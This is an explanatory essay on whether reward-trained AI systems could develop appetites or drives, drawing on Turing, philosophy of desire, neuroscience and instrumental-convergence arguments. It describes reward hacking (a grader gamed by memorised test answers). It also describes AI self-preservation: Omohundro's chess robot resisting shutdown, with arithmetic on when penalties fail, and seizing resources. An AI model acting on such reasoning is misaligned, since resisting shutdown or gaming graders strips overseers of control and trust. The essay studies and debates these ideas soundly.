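# Whether AI systems can have appetites: bodily drives, proxy goals and the motives that reward produces

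## The question, and how training by reward works

An appetite is a recurring want that holds a creature's attention, usually arises from something its body lacks, and fades for a time once satisfied. Hunger, thirst and lust are the standard examples. People have asked whether machines could have appetites for about as long as artificial intelligence (AI) has existed. The common answer is that they could not, because machines have no bodies to feed and did not evolve. On this view, they will not get hungry, lustful or bored, or wander off from their work as people do.

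But engineers now train AI systems with a numerical score called reward, which makes behaviour that scored well more likely to happen again. Animals learn from food in roughly the same way. Could such training leave a system with something that functions like an appetite, pulling its behaviour toward some outcome whether or not that outcome serves the task?

An AI system that doesn't get hungry may still have a drive, meaning any lasting tendency to pursue a kind of outcome, whether bodily or not. Even a system without drives may be dangerous, for instance if someone gives it harmful instructions.

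### Turing's list

An early form of the question appears in Turing (1950), where the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a person in typed conversation. Among the objections he expected was that machines can do a good deal, but nobody will ever build one that does X. His examples of X included being kind, learning from experience, making mistakes, telling right from wrong and doing something really new. Two others, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream, come close to appetites.

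Turing thought that people who made such claims were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. He allowed that someone might build a machine that enjoyed the strawberries, but called the attempt "idiotic". A machine's inability to enjoy them mattered to him only because it contributed to other inabilities, such as the difficulty of a machine and a person being friends as two people can be. His reply covers appetites that somebody sets out to build, but leaves open whether a machine could develop one that nobody planned.

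Turing also quoted the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, "be charmed by sex", or be "angry or depressed when it cannot get what it wants". Jefferson accepted that a machine could easily fake the outward signs of these feelings. Turing answered that nobody can check another person's feelings either, so people follow a "polite convention" of crediting one another with thought. Whether or not Turing was right, we don't have to decide whether a machine feels anything before asking whether something steers its behaviour as hunger steers an animal's.

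Turing took this approach when he described how to teach a machine. He imagined a simple "child machine" in which a reward makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur and a punishment makes them less likely. He noted that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings" in the machine. He had tried the method on one such machine and taught it a few things, but he did not consider the experiment a real success. He also thought the pupil needs some other, "unemotional" channel, because each reward or punishment carries very little information. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore before reaching the last line.

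### From predicting text to earning reward

Modern language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn through that other channel, on an enormous scale. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual order of training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. At this stage the model only makes predictions, and no one scores its conduct.

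After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore continue the same prediction training on examples of questions with good answers, until the model takes on the role of an assistant.

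In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying existing text. A grader scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. People are too slow to score every response in a long training run, so developers usually ask them to compare pairs of responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one people will prefer. The reward model's output then serves as the reward. For mathematics and programming, the grader is often a simple program that compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training with this kind of program can go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times.

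Reinforcement learning was at first a small part of training. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that made checkable rewards famous in 2025, it took about 147,000 processor hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. Lambert reports that developers have since greatly increased the computing they use after pretraining.

### The update, worked through

Researchers call the system a policy when they look at it as a rule that turns situations into actions. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, or on a coarser view the whole response. The simplest way to train a policy by reward is the policy-gradient update:

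change in parameters = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

or, in symbols,

Δθ = α · r · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the learning rate (a positive number that scales the step), r for the reward, and πθ(a | s) for the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s. The gradient points in the direction in parameter space that raises the action's log-probability fastest. A positive reward moves the parameters in that direction, a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged.

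Take a policy that faces one situation and has two actions, A and B. It stores one number for each, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. Suppose the policy takes A, the grader gives a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 1. The gradient of A's log-probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A's own logit and −0.5 for B's. The logits move to 0.5 and −0.5, and the new probability of A is

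e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 1.649 / (1.649 + 0.607) ≈ 0.73

One reward has raised the probability of A from 50% to about 73%. If the policy takes A again and receives another reward of 1, the probability rises to about 82%. This increase is smaller because the gradient shrinks as the action becomes more likely. A first reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to 27%.

In practice, trainers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average score of other responses to the same prompt, so that an action is reinforced only when its reward exceeds the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the probability of A rises to about 62% instead of 73% after A is first rewarded. If the policy takes B instead and earns nothing, the probability of A also rises to about 62%, because B's reward was below the baseline.

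This arithmetic directly reinforces only actions the policy has taken, so the method depends on a model that already succeeds occasionally. Lambert describes the training as turning behaviours that worked occasionally in the pretrained model into robust ones. The reward usually arrives once for a whole response, and several common algorithms apply that single number to every token. If a correct proof opens with a needless pleasantry, the reward makes the pleasantry more likely along with the proof. With a baseline, this effect mostly cancels over many samples, because the pleasantry also appears in failed responses. But features that regularly accompany success are still reinforced, whether or not they contributed to it.

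### Where the reward goes

The policy in the example never received any information about the reward. The number 1 entered the formula that changed the logits, and afterwards the policy took A more often. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, uses this point to argue against the common picture of training, in which a dog sits in order to get a biscuit. In Ringer's alternative, someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do, kills the rest, and repeats this until the dogs sit on command, without ever giving them a biscuit. On this view, reward works by selection, as evolution does, and offers the system no incentive.

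The comparison to breeding goes somewhat too far. As one commenter on Ringer's post pointed out, the biscuit never reaches the dog's brain either. It goes to the stomach, while signals from the tongue and nose set off chemical changes that rearrange the brain. That looks more like updating the parameters of a single network than breeding a population. But the dog also tastes the biscuit, and its memory of the taste can guide what it does next.

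In some training methods, reward does reach the system in some form. Many algorithms train a second network, a value function, to predict future reward, and developers often let it share parameters with the policy. The decision transformer takes reward as an explicit input. A language model may also have learned about reinforcement learning during pretraining, or its prompt may describe its grader. So a policy need not perceive its reward, but some can, and researchers disagree about whether a system that knows of its reward will come to want it.

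### Why the reward is a stand-in

Developers have no formula for helpfulness, so they use a reward model to estimate which answer a paid labeller would prefer. The labellers are not the eventual users, and the reward model predicts the labellers' preferences imperfectly, so Lambert treats the model's score as at best correlated with how much users benefit from the system.

Checking programs are stricter, but they test only what somebody thought to include. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to write a function that returns any number in the Fibonacci sequence, and the grader tests only the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that stored just those three answers would earn full reward. Lambert regards models as robust to over-optimisation in domains where answers can be checked, but this can be true only to the extent that the tests catch wrong solutions.

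The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with school exams. Students who know a subject better ordinarily score higher, so the score is a fair measure of knowledge. But if students have a strong enough reason to care about the score, some of them will cheat, which raises their scores without increasing their knowledge.

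To see how often this happens in reinforcement learning, Karwowski and colleagues built small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated mazes of states, in which they could specify both the true objective and an imperfect proxy. They optimised policies for the proxy under increasing pressure and tracked performance on the true objective. In 19.3% of the experiments, that performance rose and then fell, which shows that the reversal is common but not inevitable. We can't assume the same figure holds for chatbots, because the worlds were tiny and the researchers made their proxies by blending the true reward with a second, random one.

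Their explanation of the reversal is geometric. At first a policy has room to improve on both the proxy and the true objective, and both improve if the proxy points even roughly the right way. Eventually the policy reaches the limit of what its environment allows. Any further gain on the proxy then requires moving along that limit, which may lead away from the true objective. Similarly, a student who has learned all they can in a term can raise their marks further only by means other than learning.

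Trainers of language models often add a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those it started with. This limits how far the model is optimised for the reward, but the reward is still only a proxy for what the trainers want.

### Signal, behaviour and pursuit

Talking about reward makes it easy to confuse the score used to train a system with the goal the system pursues. The training signal is the score, and the behaviour is what the system does. The system's goal, if it has one, is the outcome it still steers toward when circumstances change and its old methods stop working.

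Lambert's first example of reinforcement learning is a thermostat that receives a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It may learn the rule "heater on below 70, otherwise off". These points are the reward signal, and switching the heater on and off is the behaviour. It is doubtful that this thermostat pursues anything, because if someone opens a window on a cold day, all it can do is keep running the heater.

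Even in a more capable system, behaviour during training may not show which goal the system has learned. Another commenter on Ringer's post imagined a dog being taught to calculate. The dog gets a biscuit for putting its paw on the right answer, chosen from the numbers 1 to 10, but the answer in every lesson happens to be 6. The dog puts its paw on the 6 every time. It may have learned to calculate, as the trainer intended, or, far more plausibly, to go for the 6. The trainer could find out which only by setting a question with a different answer.

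Saying that an AI system has an appetite makes a claim about what it pursues, and neither the reward nor good scores are enough to establish that. The trainer chose the reward and can watch the behaviour, but has to infer the goal from what the system does in situations where different goals would lead to different behaviour. Turing expected something similar of learning machines in general, writing that their teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent.

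## What an appetite is, and how it differs from a goal

A chess program that is trying to force checkmate has a goal. If its opponent blocks one attack, it looks for another. But it would be odd to say that the program is hungry for checkmate. A hungry person also has a goal, which is to eat, but their hunger comes and goes with the state of their body, and while it lasts they find it hard to think about anything else.

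Six features distinguish an appetite from a bare goal, and hunger has all of them. It arises from a bodily lack. It satiates, meaning that it weakens for a time after a meal. People feel it. It captures attention, so that someone who skipped lunch may struggle to follow a meeting. It can override considered judgement, as when a dieter eats something they had resolved to avoid. And it persists when it no longer serves the purpose for which it evolved. A taste for sugar and fat helped our ancestors survive when food was scarce, and people still have it when food is plentiful.

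| Mark | Hunger | Lust | Curiosity | A chess program's pursuit of mate | A thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arises from a bodily lack | Yes | Loosely | No | No | No |
| Satiates | Yes | Yes | Briefly | No | In a sense |
| Felt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Captures attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can override judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outlives its purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | In a sense | In a sense |

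Some of these entries are arguable. Lust depends on hormones, but people don't waste away without sex as they do without food. Curiosity doesn't correspond to a shortage in the body, and an answer usually satisfies it only until the next question. The thermostat switches the heater off once the room is warm, which resembles satiation, and it keeps heating the house even when nobody is there. But the shortage of warmth is in the room, not in the thermostat, and the thermostat has no other activity for that shortage to interrupt.

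The chess program fails on attention and judgement for a similar reason. Everything it computes serves the search for a good move, and it makes no judgement about what to do apart from its evaluation of moves. It will keep playing for mate when its owner would rather let a child win, and winning one game doesn't make it less likely to try to win the next.

Timing distinguishes an appetite from a goal better than whether we want something for its own sake. Somebody who wants new skates may want them for months and think of them only occasionally. Hunger returns several times a day, whether or not it is useful, and each time it produces instrumental goals, such as finding a shop that is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls a desire instrumental if it is for something only as a means to an end, and intrinsic if it is for something for its own sake. We may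 want food for its own sake, but a parent may also want a child to do well for the child's own sake, and that isn't an appetite.

### Plato's thirsty man

In the fourth book of the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates uses the conflict between appetite and judgement to argue that the soul has parts. Thirst in itself, he says, is for drink, not for good drink or a sensible amount of it. Yet thirsty people often refuse to drink. Socrates holds that nothing can act in opposite ways toward the same thing with the same part of itself at the same time. An archer who pushes and pulls a bow at once, for example, pushes with one hand and pulls with the other. So whatever holds a thirsty man back must be different from the thirst that drives him "like a beast" toward the water. Socrates calls the part that forbids drinking rational, because its refusals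 come from calculation, and the part that thirsts appetitive.

Judgement wins in the thirsty man's case, but Socrates also tells of Leontius, who was walking up to Athens from its port when he noticed corpses lying at the place of execution. He wanted to look at them, but the idea also repelled him. He resisted for a while and covered his head. Then the desire overpowered him, and he ran up to the bodies and told his eyes to take their fill. His body had no need to see corpses, so if the story is true to life, a want can defeat judgement without arising from a bodily lack.

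Conflicting motives alone don't show that reason is involved. A man who is both thirsty and sleepy has one motive for getting out of bed and another for staying there, and neither has to come from reasoning. Two competing drives in a machine wouldn't show that it was reasoning either. Leontius is a better example because he had set himself against looking, and then looked. To find the same conflict in an AI system, we would have to see it conclude that it should do one thing and then act against that conclusion because another motive was stronger.

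### Would a reward-trained system desire anything?

Whether a system trained by reward wants anything depends partly on what wanting is, which philosophers disagree about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. In the simplest version, desiring something means being disposed to act to bring it about. This has the awkward result that a woman who is disposed to stutter desires to stutter, so philosophers usually add belief to the theory. Someone who desires a mango is then disposed to do whatever they believe will get them one, such as going to the fridge or asking a friend.

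The thermostat passes the simple version of this test but fails the repaired one, because it has no beliefs about other ways to warm a room. An agent that changes its methods when the usual ones stop working has a much better claim to having desires, if we count its internal picture of the situation as a set of beliefs. On this theory, how the agent acquired the disposition doesn't matter, so training by reward can produce real desires, though an appetite requires much more than a desire.

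Critics also object that the theory leaves out some desires, since people seem able to desire what no action could bring about, such as never having been born. And some philosophers hold that merely judging something to be good can move a person to act without any desire. If so, a disposition to act isn't enough to show that desire is present.

Philosophers who make this last complaint often suggest that what is missing is pleasure. On their account, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson defends this idea by imagining creatures that cannot act but can be pleased or displeased by what happens, and he thinks they would have desires. A reward of 1 is not a pleasure, so on this theory a trained system would desire nothing unless it also felt something. The standard objection is that pleasure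 is an effect of satisfying a desire, and an effect can't be the same thing as its cause.

T. M. Scanlon's account has more to do with distraction. He describes a kind of desire in which a person's attention keeps returning to whatever seems to count in favour of something. Somebody who keeps thinking about how good a gin would be while trying to finish a tax return has a desire in this sense, even if they never get up from the desk. Reward training alone wouldn't show that an AI system has such a desire, because a policy can act efficiently toward an outcome without returning to it when it is irrelevant. A language model that repeatedly broke off from a calculation to consider the merits of some unrelated topic would be much closer to having one. Scanlon's account covers only attention to reasons, which is puzzling because a football fan's desire for a win also makes her notice the score,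 or strangers talking about the match.

Fred Dretske's and Timothy Schroeder's theories of desire bear most directly on reward. Dretske argued that a creature's desires determine which states of affairs will drive its learning. Schroeder went further, arguing that to desire something is simply to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. He based this on the brain's dopamine system, which he takes to be the common cause of the action, pleasure and attention we associate with desire.

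This theory looks like the one most favourable to machine desires, but it gives a strange answer for the training described earlier. The grader, which is separate from the policy, detects that a program has passed its tests. The policy, grader and update rule together might therefore have a desire for programs to pass their tests, while the policy alone might not. Reward-based learning ends when developers stop updating the parameters, so the desire would presumably end too, even though the system goes on behaving as before. The theory also ties a desire to what drives learning, but the dog whose every sum came to 6 could learn from correct answers and still end up going for the 6.

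De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers a way to distinguish appetites from goals. In standard reinforcement learning, reward both teaches the agent and defines what it is trying to maximise. De Font-Reaulx argues that in people, reward signals do only the teaching, by serving as evidence about what is worth having. Similarly, signals from the retina update our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having tasted anything.

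Some philosophers say that a creature desires something if it has enough of the usual features of desire, rather than any one in particular. The six marks of appetite work the same way. I am wary of any argument about machine appetites that depends on one theory of desire being right, because a capable trained agent satisfies the action theory fairly easily and may fail the pleasure theory completely.

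### Hunger as distance from a set point

Hunger's dependence on the state of the body can be put into a formula. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that bodies hold quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a preferred level, the set point. They define drive, in a narrower sense than before, as the distance of the body's present state from that point. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

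r = D(h) − D(h + k)

Here h is the present level, k is the amount the outcome adds to it, and D is the drive. For a single need, suppose D is the squared distance from a set point of 10, so D(h) = (10 − h)², and a meal adds 3 units.

- At level 4, the meal cuts the drive from 36 to 9, so it is worth 27.
- At level 7, it cuts the drive from 9 to 0 and is worth 9.
- At level 10, it raises the drive from 0 to 9 and is worth −9.

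The same food is a large reward to a starving animal and a punishment to a full one. Satiation follows from the definition of reward, so the animal needs no separate rule for when to stop. The grader in the earlier coding example, by contrast, gives the same reward for every pass.

To combine several needs into one drive, Keramati and Gutkin raise each shortfall to the power n, add the results and take the m-th root. If n is 4 and m is 2, a single need gives squared distance again, but a large shortfall in one need now lowers the value of meeting another. If an animal lacks only food, a meal that makes up a shortfall of 3 reduces the drive from 9 to 0, so it is worth 9. If the animal is also 6 units short of water, the same meal reduces the drive only from about 37.1 to 36, so it is worth about 1.1. This fits experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and it is one way an urgent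 appetite can crowd out others.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an animal that maximises this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time, as long as it values earlier rewards more than later ones. Without that preference, it would have no reason to eat sooner, because two meals that take it from 4 to 10 give a total reward of 27 + 9 = 36 whether it eats them now or next week.

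In the model, an animal estimates the benefit of a mouthful from its taste and smell because it can't wait for digestion. An older experiment supports separating the taste that teaches an animal to act from the bodily effect that makes it stop. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and made a yellow one deliver water, into the mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for another. The first group took up the yellow key and slowed down as their thirst faded, but the second group never took it up. When other animals received water by both routes, the total amount determined when they stopped, regardless of how it arrived.

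This leaves room for error, because saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but contains no calories. An animal at level 4 that mistakes it for a 3-unit meal gets a reward of 27 but stays at level 4, so the next helping gives the same reward. For very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 12, a meal at the set point gives a reward of 3 instead of −9, so the animal eats once more and stops at 13. Their simulated animals also settled above the set point. These simulations reproduce known behaviour with adjustable parameters, so they show only that a brain could work this way. The formula doesn't need a living body. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines the same kind of reward with neural networks to model eating.

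### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s Kent Berridge and his colleagues tested whether dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure animals get from food, as most researchers then believed. They needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on the animal's willingness to seek food, so they put solutions directly into rats' mouths and watched their faces. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

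*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions. They never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still licked their lips normally at sweetness and could learn to dislike a sweet taste after it had been paired with illness. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed no more pleasure in it. Berridge concluded that dopamine is responsible for "wanting", the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts on behaviour, and that "liking" depends on other mechanisms. Consistent with this, later studies found that patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards.

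Robinson and Berridge use the distinction to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to reminders of the drug, and the change can last for years. Like Leontius, they may feel intense urges that conflict with their own wishes. This can happen long after withdrawal has ended, even though they sincerely wish to quit and no longer expect to enjoy the drug much.

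Wanting can occur without a feeling of desire. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and insisted they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. If people can want something in this sense without noticing, then a machine's lack of felt desire wouldn't rule out a want that steers its behavior.

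Not everyone separates wanting and liking so sharply. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes Edmund Rolls's theory that genes specify certain rewards as goals, and that this explains both why an animal works for a reward and the emotion it feels on receiving it. This would be a simple explanation, and may describe how wanting and liking normally go together. But the dopamine-depleted rats are hard to explain unless the two can occur separately, at least when the brain is damaged.

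### Rats that stimulated their own brains

An electrode in the brain can produce a want without any bodily lack. James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, discovered this by chance, as he recalls in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. He was sending a half-second current into a rat's brain each time it entered one corner of its enclosure. The rat wandered off after the first pulse but came back, returned sooner after the second, and stayed in the corner after the third.

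In a famous experiment, reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) gave rats a lever that sent a current into their brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for another 30 minutes. The experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once, and compared the two periods. With electrodes in the septal area, a region just above the hypothalamus, rats pressed frequently and regularly for long periods when the lever worked. At some other sites the current made no difference, and at others the rats avoided it.

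Olds (1958) reports in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that a rat whose lever delivered no current pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it stepped on the lever to look out of the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. Rewarding current to the brain raised the rate to 200 presses an hour or more, and to 7,000 at the most effective sites.

Sceptics wondered whether the current merely agitated the rats, or left an itch that the next pulse relieved. To test this, Olds had hungry rats run a maze for brain stimulation. Their first run of the day averaged over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four. They had received no current since the previous day, so an itch from the last pulse couldn't explain their speed. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet, and they endured far more pain for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours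 without food did for a meal. When Olds offered stimulation during the 45 minutes a day in which rats could feed, they gave up food almost entirely and would have starved if he hadn't intervened.

Whether the rats became satiated depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed a lever for stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. A rat with a forebrain electrode pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had access for only an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. Bodily states also had some influence. Hunger increased pressing at some sites, and one castrated rat pressed only when injections had restored its testosterone.

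Olds called these sites pleasure centres, but pressing a lever measures wanting, and the rats may or may not have enjoyed the result. Either way, the current met no need, and at some sites no amount of it was enough. A want can evidently have the grip of an appetite without the lack that usually causes it or the satiation that usually ends it, which is a reason to look for each mark separately in an AI system:

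- **Lack:** Does the want grow stronger as something the system depends on runs low?
- **Satiation:** Does it weaken for a time after the system gets what it was pursuing?
- **Feeling:** Does the system feel it? Behaviour alone can't settle this.
- **Attention:** Does it draw effort away from unrelated tasks?
- **Judgement:** Does the system act on it after concluding that it should not?
- **Persistence:** Does it continue when it no longer serves the purpose that evolution or training selected it for?

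## The argument that machines have no appetites

Many scientists would expect an AI system to show none of these marks. People have appetites because of how people came to exist, they argue, and machines came to exist in a different way. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection gave people their drives, because ancestors who ate, mated and avoided injury left more descendants.
2. AI systems have no such ancestors, and no bodies to feed or protect.
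3. Nothing else in the making of an AI system produces drives.
4. So AI systems want only what people give them to want.

The facts about ancestry and bodies show only that AI systems didn't get hunger the way we did. Concluding that these systems have no drives of their own also requires ruling out every other source of drives, and most of the disagreement is about whether that is possible.

### Intelligence without wanting

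The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made this argument for a general audience in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that intelligence, like horns and claws, helps animals survive but does not itself create a drive to dominate. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct. In AI, they write, "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it.

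Zador and LeCun infer from other clever animals that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. This is reasonable evidence that a clever animal need not want power, but not that it can lack appetites, since elephants still get hungry. And because all animals evolved, comparing them can't show what an intelligence that didn't evolve would want.

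Pinker, a psychologist, makes the same distinction in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He says that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. He also dismisses the fear that a machine told to make paper clips would turn the whole world into them. He argues that understanding what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a machine clever enough to do this would not misread the order. But if being smart is separate from wanting something, a machine could understand exactly what its owner meant and still not want it.

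In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2015) compared AI systems to Buddhas, brilliant teachers who contemplate without desire, and contrasted them with animals, which are motivated and can act. The AI systems he knew had only trivial motives, no comprehensive picture of the world to connect those motives to, and a short list of possible actions, such as running a refinery or switching a furnace on and off. He thought engineers could turn such systems into beings "seething with desire", but that it would be insane to do so. His claim was therefore about the machines of 2015, and today's AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks on computers, have many more possible actions.

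*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Living things constantly rebuild their own parts, and they die if they stop. Evolution turned this need into an inner drive, and gave animals what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, mechanisms that reject a bad option before it can kill. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. A language model also depends on electricity, but data centre staff maintain the supply, and the need for power plays no part in the model's decisions. Heylighen concludes that AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values.

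Chatbots, as they now work, fail one of the tests for an appetite because they have no motive that grows stronger as their power runs low.

In his 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry denies that AI systems have standing drives of any kind. He argues that we use the word "goal" for two different things. An evolved creature's goals are a bundle of drives that it can't negotiate away, that persist across situations, and that belong to a self with a deep impulse to preserve itself. A program's goals are narrow targets that apply only in a particular context, with no self behind them. If nobody asks a chatbot anything, Boudry says, it will sit there until the end of time. Quoting the engineer Eric Drexler, he adds that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up on demand for a brief job, with no lasting entity to have the drives.

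### An airplane that could mate with birds

Some of the people most worried about AI accept much of this argument. In a 2016 interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked whether superintelligent machines would have anything like sexual desire. Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, replied that somebody would have to build it in, with great difficulty.

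To give an AI sexual desire, its builders would first have to know how to keep its wants stable while it improves itself, how to aim those wants at a precise target, and what kind of architecture being "horny" makes sense in at all. Then they could perhaps have the AI study people, identify the part of human wanting that is sexual desire, and want and experience that too. Yudkowsky compared this to building an airplane that could mate with birds, which someone could do with enough biology and aerodynamics but which the Wright brothers would have had no reason to try.

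In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes another of Yudkowsky's examples. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though the alien would find her attractive. Bostrom points out that an alien would at least have evolved, so it might well care about food, temperature, injury or its offspring, whereas an AI need not care about any of these for their own sake. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI that wanted only to count the grains of sand on a beach than one with human-like values.

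Yudkowsky and Bostrom agree with Pinker about where human drives came from, and that machines don't share that history. They also agree that intelligence brings no particular desires with it. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. But then intelligence doesn't bring kindness any more than it brings a lust for power. In Yudkowsky's fatal scenario, the AI takes people apart to use their atoms for something else, without loving or hating them.

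He expects many possible superintelligences to want matter and energy, whatever else they want, but calls this a "partial but not total convergence". He thinks that people who understood enough could build a superintelligence that didn't want to hurt anyone.

### Reasons to stay switched on

Yudkowsky relies here on an argument called instrumental convergence. Its best-known early version is *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives. Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

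Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts with any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Such a system has a reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, it can travel in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off by its own standards. Once it has removed such loops, it will act as though it were maximising the expected value of some measure of success. Omohundro then considers a robot whose measure of success is the number of chess games it wins.

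Suppose the robot expects to win 10 games a day for the next 100 days, and its owner plans to unplug it tonight. If it lets her, it will win no more games. If it spends tomorrow evading her, it loses that day's 10 wins, but with probability p it escapes and wins the other 990. Its expected number of wins from resisting is

990 × p

which is more than zero if it has any chance of success at all. The robot doesn't have to fear death, or value its own life, for the sum to come out this way.

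A designer could counteract the tendency by penalizing any resistance by the equivalent of 500 wins. The robot would then gain from resisting only if 990 × p were more than 500, which requires a chance of success above 50.5%. This penalty would restrain a clumsy robot but not one that is good at evading its owner. A penalty of 1,000 wins would restrain even a robot that was sure to succeed, but it would be too small if the robot expected to play for ten years.

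The same reasoning applies to resources. In Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot breaks into computers for processing power and robs banks to pay for chess tutors, because nothing in its measure of success counts against doing so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in Scientific American that a machine would wish to preserve itself because it can't achieve its purpose if it is dead, not because the wish is innate or because people introduced it. If that is right, Zador and LeCun overlooked a source of drives.

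An instrumental reason to do something need not be an appetite for it. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower sometimes resists. He notes that most adults have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, the chess robot's interest in staying switched on is just its judgement that staying on serves its chess, so the interest can't override that judgement or distract the robot from chess. The interest would disappear if the robot learned that a better player would replace it and that the replacement's wins would count too. It may still be a drive in the broad sense of a lasting tendency to pursue a kind of outcome, and a dangerous one.

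In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry responds that the argument conflates two meanings of "goal". No chess program has resisted being switched off when it was about to deliver mate, even though we say that such programs want to win. A chess program's goal covers a single game, or even a single move. Language models are just as indifferent to interruption, however emotional they sound. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry adds that instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

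The chess program can only make chess moves and has no information about plugs or owners, so it couldn't resist being unplugged even if it had a reason to. Omohundro's reasoning applies to a system that has a goal extending beyond its shutdown, can foresee the shutdown, and can do something about it. Bostrom states the argument for agents with goals that extend some way into the future. An ordinary chess program meets none of these conditions, so its indifference is poor evidence of how an agent that meets all of them would behave.

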